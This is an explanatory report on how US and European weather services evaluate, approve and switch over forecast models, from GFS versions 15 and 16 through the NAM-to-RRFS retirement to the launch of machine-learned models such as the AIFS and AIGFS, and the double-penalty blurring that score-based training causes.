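In 2020, before replacing version 15 of its Global Forecast System (GFS) with version 16, the US service recruited about a dozen forecasters and specialists from its regions and national centres. They compared the two models' forecasts of past events that mattered in their own areas. EMC's *GFSv16 Evaluation* (2020) gives the rating scale, on which −3 meant that version 15 was clearly better, +3 that version 16 was clearly better, and 0 that there was no visible difference. These were the average ratings:

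| Forecast | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 | Days 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | +0.26 | +0.57 | +0.34 |
| Large-scale weather pattern | +0.07 | +0.59 | +0.35 |
| Amount of rain and snow | +0.27 | +0.63 | +0.17 |
| Energy available to thunderstorms | −0.20 | +0.21 | +0.04 |

Both the ratings and the statistics showed that version 16 improved most at four to six days ahead. EMC also reported how many ratings were zero or higher, because it considered matching the old model acceptable. For thunderstorm energy, 75% of the short-range ratings were "as good or better", but the average was below zero because many of these were zeros and the negative ratings included several of −2 and −3.

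These were rough judgements, and the evaluators knew which model had produced which map. One of them, Mike Fowle, called his own review an "eyeball test". Another, Warren Blier, rated four events in the western United States. Version 16 averaged −1 at long range, +0.5 at medium range and 0 at short range, and he called the result "basically a toss up". Thirteen days later, the Western Region officially recommended implementing the upgrade. The region may have had other evidence, but its one-word recommendation could not express his doubts.

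Forecasters can also notice things that the usual scores leave out. In Alaska, they followed the remains of Typhoon Bavi through twenty successive runs over five days. Version 16 predicted much the same track from run to run, close to the one the storm took, while version 15's track kept shifting and needed a last-minute correction. An average error treats each forecast separately, so it doesn't measure this consistency. Consistency matters because the GFS runs every six hours, and people who issue warnings can't keep changing their message that often.

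*GFS V16.0.0* (Yang and Manikin, 2020) presented the statistics and the recommendations to EMC's change control board on 30 September. For the atmosphere, ten of the twelve recommendations were in favour, including one from a power company, and two were neutral. The Storm Prediction Center, which forecasts severe thunderstorms, was neutral. The new model's soil was too dry, so it underestimated the energy available to summer storms even more than version 15 did. The National Hurricane Center was also neutral. Version 16 predicted the formation of more storms and did so earlier, but it raised more false alarms, and its Atlantic storm tracks tended to be too far to the right.

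The upgrade would also replace a separate wave model. One recommendation was in favour of this, one was neutral, and one, from the Ocean Prediction Center, was against. The Center found that the new model forecast wave heights less accurately in the North Atlantic and off the West Coast. The old model had coastal grids with a spacing of about 7 km, while the new one used about 16 km over most of the oceans. Yang and Manikin pointed to two cases in which the old model had forecast waves that were too high on the open sea. They thought the new one might be better for the largest waves, but the statistics mostly reflected smaller waves.

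The National Weather Service (2021) scheduled the switch for 22 March 2021 despite the marine forecasters' objection. Counting recommendations isn't enough to decide such a case, because the few offices with doubts may be the ones whose work suffers most. A gate should therefore include a record of who objects and what they expect to lose.

### GFS version 15: approved in October, paused in February

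Version 15 had a more difficult evaluation. The new version replaced the model's *dynamical core*, the part that calculates how the air moves, in the biggest change to it since 1980. More than a hundred scientists, modellers, programmers and technicians took part in the testing, according to Government Technology. Brian Gross, director of EMC, explained what had happened in a letter to users dated 30 March 2019.

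EMC froze the code on 7 March 2018 and started a live parallel run on 1 April. It also ran the model on three years of past weather, from May 2015 to May 2018. The official evaluation ran from 25 May to 10 September, and field offices had until 24 September to send their recommendations. NCEP's director received the results on 1 October, and that month his office approved plans to launch the model during the winter. EMC's September schedule set the launch for 24 January 2019 (EMC, 2018).

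EMC found and fixed two faults during the evaluation. Snow was not melting properly in warm conditions, so in July developers changed how the model passes snow amounts to its land surface. The model was also miscalculating the solar zenith angle, a measure of the sun's height in the sky, which affects how much sunlight reaches the ground. EMC corrected this in September.

Both repairs had side effects that became clear the following winter. In storms close to freezing, the model now piled up too much snow. It had been calculating snow from all the precipitation that fell in cold conditions, even if some of it was rain. Suppose a storm drops 20 mm of water, a quarter of it as snow, and each millimetre of frozen water makes about a centimetre of snow. Counting all the water as snow gives about 20 cm instead of 5 cm.

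Correcting the sun angle worsened an existing *cold bias* (a tendency to forecast temperatures that are too low) in the lower atmosphere. The old error had apparently been masking part of this bias. The stronger bias then added to the excess snow. In the autumn, EMC separately found that a wrong setting for ice clouds was making the analysis too cold in the polar regions.

On 26 February 2019 the Weather Service paused the launch. Novak (2019), in *GFS Version 15 Model Implementation Schedule is Paused*, told users about the excess snow and the cold bias, which he said had become more prominent after late September. He called feedback from people examining the output "crucial". The service still asks for such feedback. Yang (2026), in *Soliciting Public Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade*, invited comments on version 17, which EMC proposed to launch in October.

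EMC made three corrections:

- it based snow on the share of precipitation that actually falls frozen;
- it let rain, snow, soft hail and ice interact with sunlight and heat according to their own properties, such as particle size;
- it corrected the ice setting in the analysis.

It then reran the forecasts from mid-December 2018 and continued into live running. It also reran part of the hurricane season, from 26 August to 31 October. Gross called the results promising. Both faults had shrunk, especially in the first four days of the forecast, and the gains that had persuaded the director in October remained, including better forecasts of large-scale patterns, hurricane tracks up to five days ahead and summer rain. However, the model was still too cold in two case studies, a January cold outbreak and a February storm in the east. It still produced too much snow in the medium range.

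The corrected model joined the public live run on 22 April (Gross, 2019, *Update to GFS v15 parallel on nomads*). NCEP announced on 6 May that it was lifting the pause. *Upgrade to the GFS to V15.1* (Gross, 2019) justified the decision by citing the model's "overall advantages". According to EMC, the final 30-day technical test ran from 3 May to 1 June. The model went into service on 12 June 2019.

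NCEP told users about the remaining faults. Maxson (2019), in *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to V15.1 Effective June 12, 2019*, warned of a cold bias that grows with lead time and occasional excessive snow in the medium range. On launch day, NOAA's *GFS Model Upgrade Impacts on ESPC Products* (2019) repeated the cold bias warning for users of satellite products that rely on GFS data. Forecasters could not correct this bias by adding the same number of degrees to every forecast, because it grew with lead time. Because the upgrade launched in June, the excess snow would matter little in the United States for several months.

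### How version 15 performed in service

The tests had shown substantial gains in hurricane forecasting. Weather Underground's *NOAA’s New Global Model* (2019) reports that the new model's four-day track errors in the Atlantic averaged under 120 nautical miles, compared with more than 140 for the old model. False alarms about new storms fell by 48% in the Atlantic and 33% in the eastern Pacific. But the old model's tracks were more accurate beyond six days, and the new model was slightly more likely to miss a storm's formation.

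The cold bias persisted in service. UFS Case Studies' *2020 January Cold Blast* describes a later rerun of a cold outbreak with the physics of version 15.2. The simulated winds brought more cold air from Canada into the Midwest than the GFS analysis showed. When Yang and Manikin compared versions 15 and 16 in September 2020, they still described a known low-level cold bias in version 15 that worsened with lead time. Version 16 reduced the bias at longer lead times, but version 15 had already been in service for fifteen months and would not be replaced for another half a year.

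Version 15 also had faults that users had not been warned about. In a few cases during its first winter, it predicted temperatures in the lower atmosphere that were too high. A forecast issued on 20 January 2020, for example, predicted rain three and a half days later over parts of Iowa, Illinois, Wisconsin and Missouri, where snow fell instead. A forecaster who had learned to expect too much cold and snow from this model would have been poorly prepared for this error.

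### What went wrong with the evidence

The director approved the model before the live run had been through a winter. The three years of reruns included winters, but they showed only how the version that EMC reran would behave. They covered weather up to May 2018, and the official evaluation closed on 10 September, the same month as the sun-angle repair. The reruns therefore almost certainly lacked that repair, and they may have lacked the July snow repair too. The model that the director approved was slightly different from the one the evaluators had judged.

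The timing was particularly bad for the snow repair because the northern hemisphere had little snow in July on which to test it live. Rerunning one past winter with both repairs could have shown the problem before the October decision, but reruns are slow. In 2020, EMC's reruns of version 16 processed between four and seven forecast cycles a day, and each day of weather has four cycles. At that speed, a 90-day winter would take seven weeks to three months. EMC would have had to delay the approval or accept the risk that a problem would appear in winter.

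EMC's original launch date of 24 January was also risky, because the model would have gone into service a month before the pause. The live run might still have revealed the fault in time, since winter had already begun, but the delay gave people longer to notice it while forecasters were still using the old model. A gate is poorly designed if it depends on a delay to cover the relevant season.

The corrections of early 2019 created the same difficulty. When Gross wrote his letter, EMC had tested the corrected model on about three and a half months of winter and early spring and two months of a hurricane season, compared with three years for the original version. EMC had at least chosen periods that could show whether the corrections fixed the faults and preserved the hurricane gains. Weather Underground later reported hurricane results for the corrected model that included storms from earlier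 seasons.

NCEP's rule of restarting the 30-day technical test after a repair doesn't solve this, because a test run in May can't show how the repair affects forecasts of snowstorms. After each repair, the developers should list which earlier results it could have changed and rerun the model on enough weather to replace them. That means a winter if the repair changed how the model handles snow, and probably every season if it changed how the model handles sunlight. If there isn't time, the people deciding should at least know which results came from an earlier version.

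EMC's version 16 evaluation also included a mid-test change. A correction to the calculation of thunderstorm energy entered the rerun of summer 2019 on 15 August, so most of that summer's output lacked it.

### Faults that parallel runs missed

The wind-direction error that a forecaster found in version 4 of the NAM was still present at launch, although NCEP records that EMC had been ready to hand over the new version six months earlier, in September 2016. Scores for the model's main output would not necessarily reveal such an error, because it can arise when a program converts the winds for a particular grid.

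Other faults affected the forecast itself. On 5 September 2012, NCEP fixed an error in the land-surface part of the GFS that had made warm-season forecasts too cool and moist. NCEP's public log, *Upcoming Changes*, records the fix but not when the error entered the model or who found it. On 4 December that year, NCEP fixed how visibility and cloud-base height were calculated in part of its short-range ensemble, which had undergone a major upgrade in August. Nothing in the log links the fault to that upgrade, so it may have been older.

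The documents on GFS version 15 give a clearer example of a regression. Less than five months after launch, Maxson (2019) announced in *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems to v15.2.0* a fix for several land variables that had wrong values over water. The fix would remove false soil moisture along coastlines and make the output more consistent with version 14. The same update reduced temperature errors in small lakes, though those errors may have existed before version 15.

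How often parallel runs catch such faults before launch is unknown. The catch rate would be:

catch rate = faults found before launch ÷ (faults found before launch + faults found afterwards)

Five entries in NCEP's log from 2009 to 2012 mention bug fixes, and one of them covers several bugs in the GFS. Even if the log counted every fault found in service, calculating the share of faults that the tests caught would also require the number they found. Five missed faults would mean a catch rate of 50% if the tests had caught another five, and 90% if they had caught 45. White reports in an undated presentation, without giving a number, that EMC's evaluation group "found many problems" and heard about many others.

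Gross's letter describes five problems found in version 15 before launch: the snow that didn't melt, the wrong sun angle, the ice setting, the excess snow and the cold bias. The repairs had caused or worsened the last two. At least two more problems were found in service, the false soil moisture and the occasional low-level warming. By this rough count, five of seven problems, or 71%, were caught before launch. But the count covers only one upgrade and gives a misplaced strip of wet soil the same weight as a false snowstorm. It also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed or written about, and it includes the cold bias as caught, although the model went into service with it.

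## Switching over and retiring the old model

When users find a fault after launch, a weather service can repair the new model or return to the old one. Returning is easy only while the old model can still run and users' programs still accept its output. On 31 July 2025, ECMWF launched version 1.1 of its machine-learned model, which no longer forecast false rain at fixed spots, but the files had faulty metadata (labels that programs use to identify the data). According to its blog, ECMWF switched back the next day, corrected the metadata, set up a parallel test and scheduled a second launch for 27 August.

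In a much larger switch on 3 November 2026, the US National Weather Service replaced the NAM and three other regional systems with the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) and retired all four the same day.

### What changes besides the model

A new model's output files usually differ from the old model's. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-48 Updated* (2026) lists the RRFS's file names and grids. It urges users to check that their decoders, the programs that read the files, can handle changes in the order, scaling and volume of the data.

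Some output also comes less often. One of the retired systems, the High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF), sent hourly forecasts by satellite for the first 30 hours of its main US runs. Its successor sends them every three hours, so a program that relies on hourly data from the satellite will be missing two-thirds of it. The hourly data is still available from a public server.

A replacement model can also change what a product means. HREF's snow forecasts used a fixed ratio of one centimetre of snow to each millimetre of water. The new forecasts use a ratio that varies, as Pyle explains in *RRFS/REFS Webinar*, a set of slides for users. Ten millimetres of water used to mean 10 cm of snow, but it might now mean 6 cm of wet snow or 15 cm of powder. A county that sends out its ploughs at 10 cm may need a different threshold.

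A program scheduled for a fixed time will read an incomplete forecast if it starts before all the new model's files have arrived. NSF Unidata, which supplies weather data to US universities, gives the new timetable in *Rapid Refresh Forecast System and RRFS Ensemble Forecast System Output Availability*. RRFS files begin to arrive by satellite about 1.5 hours after a model run starts and take another 1.5 to 2 hours to come in.

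### Corrections tuned to the old model's errors

Statistical corrections can make forecasts worse when a model's errors change, as the false wind warnings of 2011 showed. ECMWF therefore recalibrates ecPoint, its rainfall program, for every new model cycle. For each grid box, ecPoint uses a decision tree to identify the type of weather, then multiplies the model's rainfall by a set of factors for that type. This gives the range of totals that a rain gauge somewhere in the box might record.

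The first branch depends on the convective share of the rain, which cycle 50r1 changed. If the old model forecast 10 mm of rain, 8 mm of it convective, the share was 0.8. This was above the old tree's highest threshold, 0.75, so ecPoint treated the rain as showers. If the new model counts 40% of that convective rain as non-convective, the share falls to 0.48. The old tree would then treat the same shower as more widespread rain, and would probably give too low a chance of a local downpour.

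The new tree needs about 2,000 past cases for each end branch, up from about 200. With 1,400 end branches, it needs at least 2.8 million cases, compared with 80,000 for the old tree. A centre can gather these before launch only if the candidate model has already made forecasts for many days with known rainfall. ECMWF also told users to delete and recreate some of their saved charts, because the old ones might not work properly.

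The NAM's statistical guidance ended without a direct successor. Model Output Statistics (MOS) are equations that turn a model's output into forecasts for particular weather stations. Staff fit them to past forecasts and observations, so the equations correct one model's usual errors and don't suit another model's.

The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 25-73* (2025) explains that the NAM MOS had to end with the NAM. It recommends statistics based on the global model (GFS MOS) or the National Blend of Models, which combines several models. The Service has no plans for a version based on the RRFS. One user found the Blend useful but objected that it hides which models a forecast came from.

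The NAM suited this method because it had stopped changing. The National Weather Service expected its 2017 update to the equations to be the last, since the model itself was frozen.

Some of the Service's aviation forecasts of storms, lightning and rain also used the NAM MOS as an input, and the Service planned to use the GFS MOS instead until staff could recalibrate them. Pilots also lost the text tables of winds and temperatures at different heights, which relied on NAM data, according to AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026). The Service is directing pilots to graphical forecasts instead, as Ryan reports in *NWS Discontinues Traditional Winds Aloft Forecast Tables* (2026).

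### How the RRFS reached service

The RRFS covers North America on a 3 km grid. It runs hourly, forecasting 84 hours ahead in four of the day's runs and 18 hours ahead in the rest. Together with its ensemble, REFS, it replaced the NAM, the HREF, the Short-Range Ensemble Forecast (SREF) and the High-Resolution Window, which continues only for Guam. Pyle's reasons for retiring so many systems at once were that some covered the same areas at about the same resolution and none had had a major upgrade since 2021. Maintaining them also slowed other development, and moving them to new computers was "a huge concern".

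The official evaluation ran from 14 April to 30 June 2025, according to the Environmental Modeling Center's *RRFS/REFS v1.0 OFFICIAL EVALUATION* (2025). NCEP's director received a briefing on 8 August, and the code hand-off followed in December. Pyle describes the results as broadly comparable with those of the existing high-resolution models. The RRFS forecast the timing and position of severe storms well, but it predicted too much rain in heavy events and too much low cloud. It also predicted too much moisture near the ground in dry parts of the West, which matters for fire-weather forecasts, and it made the Great Salt Lake too large.

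In spring 2026, participants in a severe-weather experiment rated the old and new ensembles from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which. They rated the ensembles about equally for first-day forecasts, with averages all between 5.89 and 6.23.

The launch date slipped repeatedly. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 25-41* (2025) proposed early 2026. The later dates come from the Service's notices, the Registry of Open Data on AWS's *NOAA North American Mesoscale Forecast System (NAM)*, and *Upcoming US Model Changes*, where the forum moderator TheRadarGuy followed the delays.

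| Date of plan | Parallel data for users | Planned switch |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | No date | Early 2026 |
| December 2025 | No date | About April 2026 |
| 12 May 2026 | 9 June | 31 August |
| 2 June 2026 | 7 July | 31 August |
| 6 July 2026 | 11 August | 6 October |
| Later updates | Began 12 August | 14 October, then 3 November |

The developers used the delays to correct the lake and the moisture error. The model that went into service therefore differed slightly from the one that evaluators had judged, as with version 15 of the GFS. Pyle illustrates the moisture correction by comparing a 12-hour forecast that used the old calculation with a 6-hour forecast that used the new one, so the shorter lead time may account for some of the improvement.

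The delays also gave users 83 days with the parallel data, up from 55 under the plan of 2 June. That was one day more than ECMWF's users had with cycle 50r1, but the American users had to adapt to a different model, while ECMWF's were adapting to a new version of the same one. The 83 days also fell between August and early November, before winter.

### Postponing a switch in severe weather

The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-47* (2026) schedules the switch for 12:00 UTC. If the Service has declared a Critical Weather Day or an Enhanced Caution Event, or if other significant weather is occurring or likely, it postpones the switch to 12:00 UTC on the next weekday without such weather.

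The rule makes it less likely that something will break during the switch while people urgently need warnings. But the notice doesn't define "significant weather", which leaves the Service a lot of discretion. The Service went ahead with the switch on 3 November, after several days of extreme rain in Florida. Gerard (2026) reported that day, in *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida*, that some places had received more than 20 inches (about 500 mm) in three days. In a country as large as the United States, a stricter reading might leave very few days for a switch.

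The rule delays a switch only by days, so it can't prevent one at the start of a difficult season. The RRFS went into service just before forecasters' first winter without the NAM.

### The request for a warm and a cold season

The National Weather Service held a webinar for users on 25 June 2026 and published its answers in *Webinar Notes* (2026). One user said losing the NAM "cold turkey" would hurt forecasters. The model had major flaws, but forecasters had spent decades learning to allow for them. Another asked why the Service would not run the NAM and the RRFS side by side for a full warm season and a full cold season.

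The Service replied that it lacked the computing power and bandwidth to run and distribute both. It added that data from the developmental RRFS had been publicly available for over a year. The only buffer would be the final stability test of at least 30 days.

Both systems ran from August to November, and the public could get data from both. The Service presumably lacked the capacity to do this for a whole year, or to give both models full operational support. It had already assigned the computing power that the retirements would free.

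The year of developmental data allowed any forecaster who downloaded it to compare the two models throughout the winter of 2025–26. But the data came from an earlier version of the model, and a forecaster in the West who had learned to allow for its moist air would have had to stop after the correction. McPheeters (2026), in *RRFS now pre-production*, told users of the weather software LuckGrib that the data had changed in several ways when the model left early access.

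Access to the data was also uneven. In *RRFS/REFS Data* (2026), a mailing-list reply from August, Sean of Unidata told a user that the data would reach Unidata's feed only once the model was operational. Universities could get it earlier from the Weather Service's server, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison did, but they could not test their usual feed with it.

The clearest known regression was in forecasting *cold-air damming*, in which cold air becomes trapped against the eastern side of the Appalachians. Rain falling through this shallow layer can freeze on the roads. The Service acknowledged that the NAM handles these events well and that the RRFS probably does worse. It had not assessed this comprehensively, and it called the problem a priority for later versions.

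Another user relied on the NAM's maps of rotation and moisture aloft to forecast rain, and doubted that the RRFS offered the same detail. The Service answered that the RRFS forecasts rain better on average and asked for specific examples, but this didn't establish whether the user's own method still works. The Service gave a more useful answer to a question about derechos, long-lived windstorms driven by thunderstorms. Specialists examined three from that month and found the new systems about as good as the old. Three events are weak evidence, but the check was quick. The Service could have published a similar comparison for damming, using the developmental forecasts from the previous winter.

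The users did get two changes. After the webinar, the Service moved the launch to October to allow more time for testing. It also added coarser output for all of North America, because the full-resolution files were too large to distribute.

### What same-day retirement costs

Retiring the NAM on launch day removed the quickest remedy for a serious fault. ECMWF could undo its 2025 switch because the previous version was still ready to run. Neither of the Service's notices describes a way to bring the NAM back. Notice 26-47 says the Service would take the old software off its public site at retirement and provide it only on request, without support. The Service could probably restart the NAM, but it would need to find computing power. Gerard also points out that staff have to keep updating even an old model's code as observing systems and networks change.

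The main fallback is the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), which the Service kept. It covers the contiguous United States and Alaska, also on a 3 km grid. It isn't a full substitute, because it doesn't cover Hawaii or Puerto Rico and its forecasts don't reach as far ahead. The global model fills both gaps, but in less detail.

Some downstream users had no fallback. Nadocast, an AI system that forecasts the probability of severe weather, was trained on HREF data and needed new HREF data for each forecast. Gerard reports that it stopped producing forecasts when the HREF ended. Its developers were testing a version based on REFS, but he knew of no firm plan to launch it. Training such systems requires a long record of a model's past forecasts, and the Service has no plans for a public archive of RRFS data. Gerard argues that weather services will have to consider these dependent systems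 before they retire a model.

Forecasters also lost the chance to learn the new model's errors by comparing it with a familiar one. The Service had given them that chance before, when it kept its old seasonal system running for about a year and a half. A full year of overlap would have been expensive, but the Service could have kept the NAM for one winter, perhaps with two runs a day instead of four and fewer products. That would have covered the damming season with well under half the computing needed for a full year, though staff would still have had to maintain the code.

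Users of the HRRR will get the long overlap that NAM users asked for. The Service originally planned to retire the HRRR with the first version of the RRFS, but abandoned that plan in 2023. The HRRR will now stay, without further development, until a later RRFS with a new dynamical core replaces it, possibly from 2028. The Service says that the RRFS must first perform as well as or better than the HRRR "overall", with no single benchmark to meet. The Service also judged the RRFS as good as or better than the NAM overall, even though it is likely to do worse on cold-air damming, so meeting the overall standard doesn't guarantee that the RRFS will keep the HRRR's particular strengths.

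## Machine-learned weather models at the same gate

Weather services have run AI models beside their physics models since 2023. ECMWF and NOAA have since put AI models into service, but they still run their physics models.

A physics model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from equations for how air moves, warms and carries water. Most learned models contain no such equations. Their developers take decades of past analyses and adjust millions of internal numbers until the model, given the atmosphere at one time, closely predicts it six hours later. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, has 36.7 million of these numbers. It uses each prediction as input for the next, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. Developers train most learned models on ERA5, a record of about 40 years that ECMWF made by analysing old observations with its 2016 system. They often then *fine-tune* the model by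 training it a little further on recent analyses like those it will start from in service.

Learned models can fail for reasons unrelated to the physics. GraphCast's training gives almost no weight to the highest levels of the atmosphere. When NOAA's developers adapted the model, its errors above the 100 hPa level (about 16 km up) were larger than the physics model's. Learned models can also produce physically inconsistent values. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF limited its model's output to prevent this, which substantially improved the rain forecasts.

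### ECMWF's live runs and the AIFS

ECMWF started by running other developers' models. By early 2026 it was running four: Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. It ran them twice a day from its own analysis and showed some of their forecasts on its public charts. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry write in *Farewell to the external AI models* (2026) that these runs helped people understand the new kind of forecast, and that the models inspired ECMWF to build its own.

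That model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), ran experimentally for some months and became operational on 25 February 2025, "side by side" with the physics model, the IFS. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. The AIFS has a coarser grid, with 28 km spacing compared with 9 km for the IFS. An ensemble version followed on 1 July (ECMWF 2025, slides). This was no longer a shadow deployment, because users could now act on the AIFS's output, but they could still use the IFS for anything the AIFS did badly.

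The physics upgrade of May 2026, cycle 50r1, made some of the learned models less accurate. From 21 January to 20 March, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started the models from the new cycle's analyses and compared the results with forecasts started from the old cycle's. The IFS had improved, and Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before, but GraphCast, Aurora and the AIFS got worse. These three had been fine-tuned, which improves forecasts but ties a model more closely to one kind of analysis. GraphCast's forecasts, for example, became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because of the new treatment of sea ice.

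ECMWF had five months of prototype data from the new cycle to retrain the AIFS. Fine-tuning on the new data alone either overfitted the model to that small sample or taught it too little. Mixing the new data with older analyses worked better and produced version 2.

Whether version 2 was an improvement depended on the comparison. The 30% loss in Arctic temperature scores appeared when version 2 started from the new analysis and version 1.1 started from the old one. When both started from the new analysis, version 2 did better. The second comparison is more useful for the decision, because the old analysis would no longer be available after the switch. The first still matters to users because it shows the change they would notice.

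ECMWF launched version 2 with cycle 50r1 on 12 May 2026 and ended the outside models' live runs the same day (ECMWF, 2026). Besides the losses in GraphCast and Aurora, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues point out that Aurora and Pangu-Weather don't forecast rain, and that newer models from the same research groups have superseded GraphCast and FourCastNet. Several national weather services also now publish live forecasts from their own learned models.

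The launch had some of the usual file problems. ECMWF had planned to add snow depth to the AIFS but dropped it because of unresolved issues. One user reported on ECMWF's forum that the map grid now started at a different longitude. ECMWF had not intended the change and fixed it the next day. Another user could not find the ensemble averages. Staff checked the file for hour 240 and found the data there, but the user then sent an example from hour 300. Everything after hour 240 was missing, and staff had to regenerate it.

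### NOAA's three additions

NOAA launched three systems on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The AIGFS, a version of GraphCast fine-tuned partly on NOAA's analyses, makes a single forecast. The AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 such forecasts. The HGEFS combines those 31 with the 31 members of the GEFS, the physics-based ensemble.

Tabas, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the main evaluation before launch in *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction*. They fine-tuned the model on data up to the end of 2022 and tested it on 730 forecasts from 2023. Ten days ahead, the model's error for the 500 hPa height was about 10% smaller than that of the GFS, the physics model, but its errors were larger for many variables in the first two days. Its forecasts of tropical storm tracks were better than the GFS's, but its intensity forecasts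 in the Atlantic were worse at every lead time.

The results also depended on the reference data. The learned model's temperatures near the ground were worse than the GFS's for the first four or five days when judged against NOAA's analysis, but better from the second day when judged against ERA5, the dataset on which GraphCast was originally trained.

The other dates come from NOAA's *Past MEG Presentations*, NOAA's *Change Log* and the National Weather Service's notices:

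| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 April 2024 | Live experimental forecasts begin |
| 24 October 2024 | Developers present the model to the Model Evaluation Group |
| March 2025 | Tabas and colleagues publish their evaluation |
| May 2025 | Live demonstration of the single forecast and the ensemble begins |
| 17 December 2025 | Launch |
| 17 June 2026 | Public verification pages open |
| 27 July 2026 | AIGFS version 1.1 replaces version 1.0 |

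The AIGFS had therefore run live in some form for nearly twenty months before launch, far longer than the 30-day test that NCEP requires of a physics model. But the model changed during that time, and outsiders had little evidence about the version that went into service. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, summarised the results in October and said a fuller review would follow within weeks. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced the public verification pages six months after launch. Shi, Bentley and colleagues, in *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, call standardised verification "critical to building operational trust". Their results show that the AIGFS predicted large-scale patterns significantly better than the GFS.

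According to Wang and colleagues, the AIGFS needs about 0.3% as much computing as the GFS, although its grid is about half as fine. The AIGEFS needs 9% as much as a physics ensemble at the same resolution. The HGEFS beat both of its parts on all the major variables, probably because learned and physics models make different errors that partly cancel. It also has twice as many members as either part, which usually improves an ensemble's score. But it forecast hurricane intensity less accurately than the physics ensemble alone.

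The GFS was also fairly easy to beat on storm tracks in 2025. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports preliminary figures in which the GFS had the worst Atlantic track forecasts of the public models compared. The comparison did not include ECMWF's models.

### How a score becomes a target

Tabas and colleagues think the weak storms most likely came from training the model to minimize mean squared error. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 m/s at one of two towns, with equal probability. A model that forecasts the storm at the first town is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong at both towns, and its squared errors add up to 20² + 20² = 800, so the average is 400. Forecasting an extra 10 m/s at both towns always gives a total of 10² + 10² = 200. Training therefore pushes the model towards forecasting a weak, spread-out storm,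 even though such a storm cannot occur.

Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*. It already distorted the scores of physics models, as with the GFS's weakened winds in 2010, but those models' equations kept producing sharp storms regardless of the score. A learned model is trained to improve its score, so the penalty also affects the forecasts it produces.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much blurring pays. Let the real variations in some quantity have a standard deviation of 1, the forecast variations a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the two be ρ. Then:

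mean squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The mean squared error is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variations (σ = 1) has a mean squared error of 1, and one with variations half as strong (σ = 0.5) has 0.75. The root mean square error falls by 13%, which would look like an excellent upgrade on a scorecard, although the forecast contains no more information than before.

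One remedy is to change what the training rewards. Subich and colleagues split each weather map into waves of different lengths and score the strength of the waves separately from their position. For a single wavelength, their adjusted error is:

adjusted error = (σ − 1)² + 2 × max(σ², 1) × (1 − ρ)

With the same correlation of 0.5, the realistic forecast scores 1 and the blurred one 1.25, so blurring no longer improves the score. Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast this way in about 26 GPU-days, compared with about a GPU-year to train a model of this size from scratch. The fine-tuned model realistically represented features as small as 160 km, down from 1,250 km before, and its forecasts of cyclone strength and strong surface winds improved.

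NOAA adopted a similar method in AIGFS version 1.1. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) says the upgrade improves storm intensity and rain and reduces blurring, but gives no figures. The Service issued the notice at 19:20 UTC on 27 July, and the change took effect with that day's 12:00 run. Under NCEP's procedure for physics models, users would have had about five weeks' warning.

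In its change log, NOAA credits the new method to version 1.0 instead and describes that version's hurricane intensity forecasts as already comparable to the GFS's. That is probably a mistake. Wang and colleagues described the intensity forecasts as "somewhat degraded" two months before launch, and CBS News reported at the launch that NOAA was still working on the hurricane forecasts. A forecaster who relied on the log would have put too much trust in version 1.0's forecasts of storm winds.

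Another remedy is to train a whole ensemble on the CRPS, which rewards realistic spread. In the two-town example, suppose an ensemble has two forecasts, each with the full storm over a different town. At each town, the average distance from the outcome is 10 m/s, and subtracting half the average distance between members, which is 5 m/s, gives a score of 5. Two identical blurred forecasts score 10, which is worse. Each member can therefore keep its storm at full strength, and the uncertainty appears as disagreement between members. ECMWF trained its AIFS ensemble this way.

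Evaluators can also look for blurring directly. ECMWF's scorecards for the AIFS include a column for *forecast activity*, the standard deviation of the forecast's departures from normal. If a candidate's error and activity both fall, some of the improvement may come from blurring. In version 2 of the AIFS, activity rose while the error scores got slightly worse. GraphCast's developers tested for blurring by comparing the models after optimally blurring them, and GraphCast still had an advantage.

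### Weather outside the training record

Blurring is one reason to doubt learned models in extreme weather. Another is that the most extreme events may have no precedent in the training data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics models on typhoon tracks overall but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

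In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on records from 2018 and 2020. The 2020 set had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, according to Physics World. ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast did better than the learned models. Zhang told the University of Geneva that the learned models behave as if they had an "implicit ceiling" set by the extremes in their training data, which covers 1979 to 2017.

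Wessel and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair. A model trained on squared error forecasts the average of what might happen, while a single physics run forecasts one of the possibilities. Counting only the days when a record was broken also favours the forecast that predicts extremes more often. In more than 80% of the heat records they examined, the single physics run was hotter than the average of ECMWF's own physics ensemble. The difference therefore comes at least partly from comparing one run with an average.

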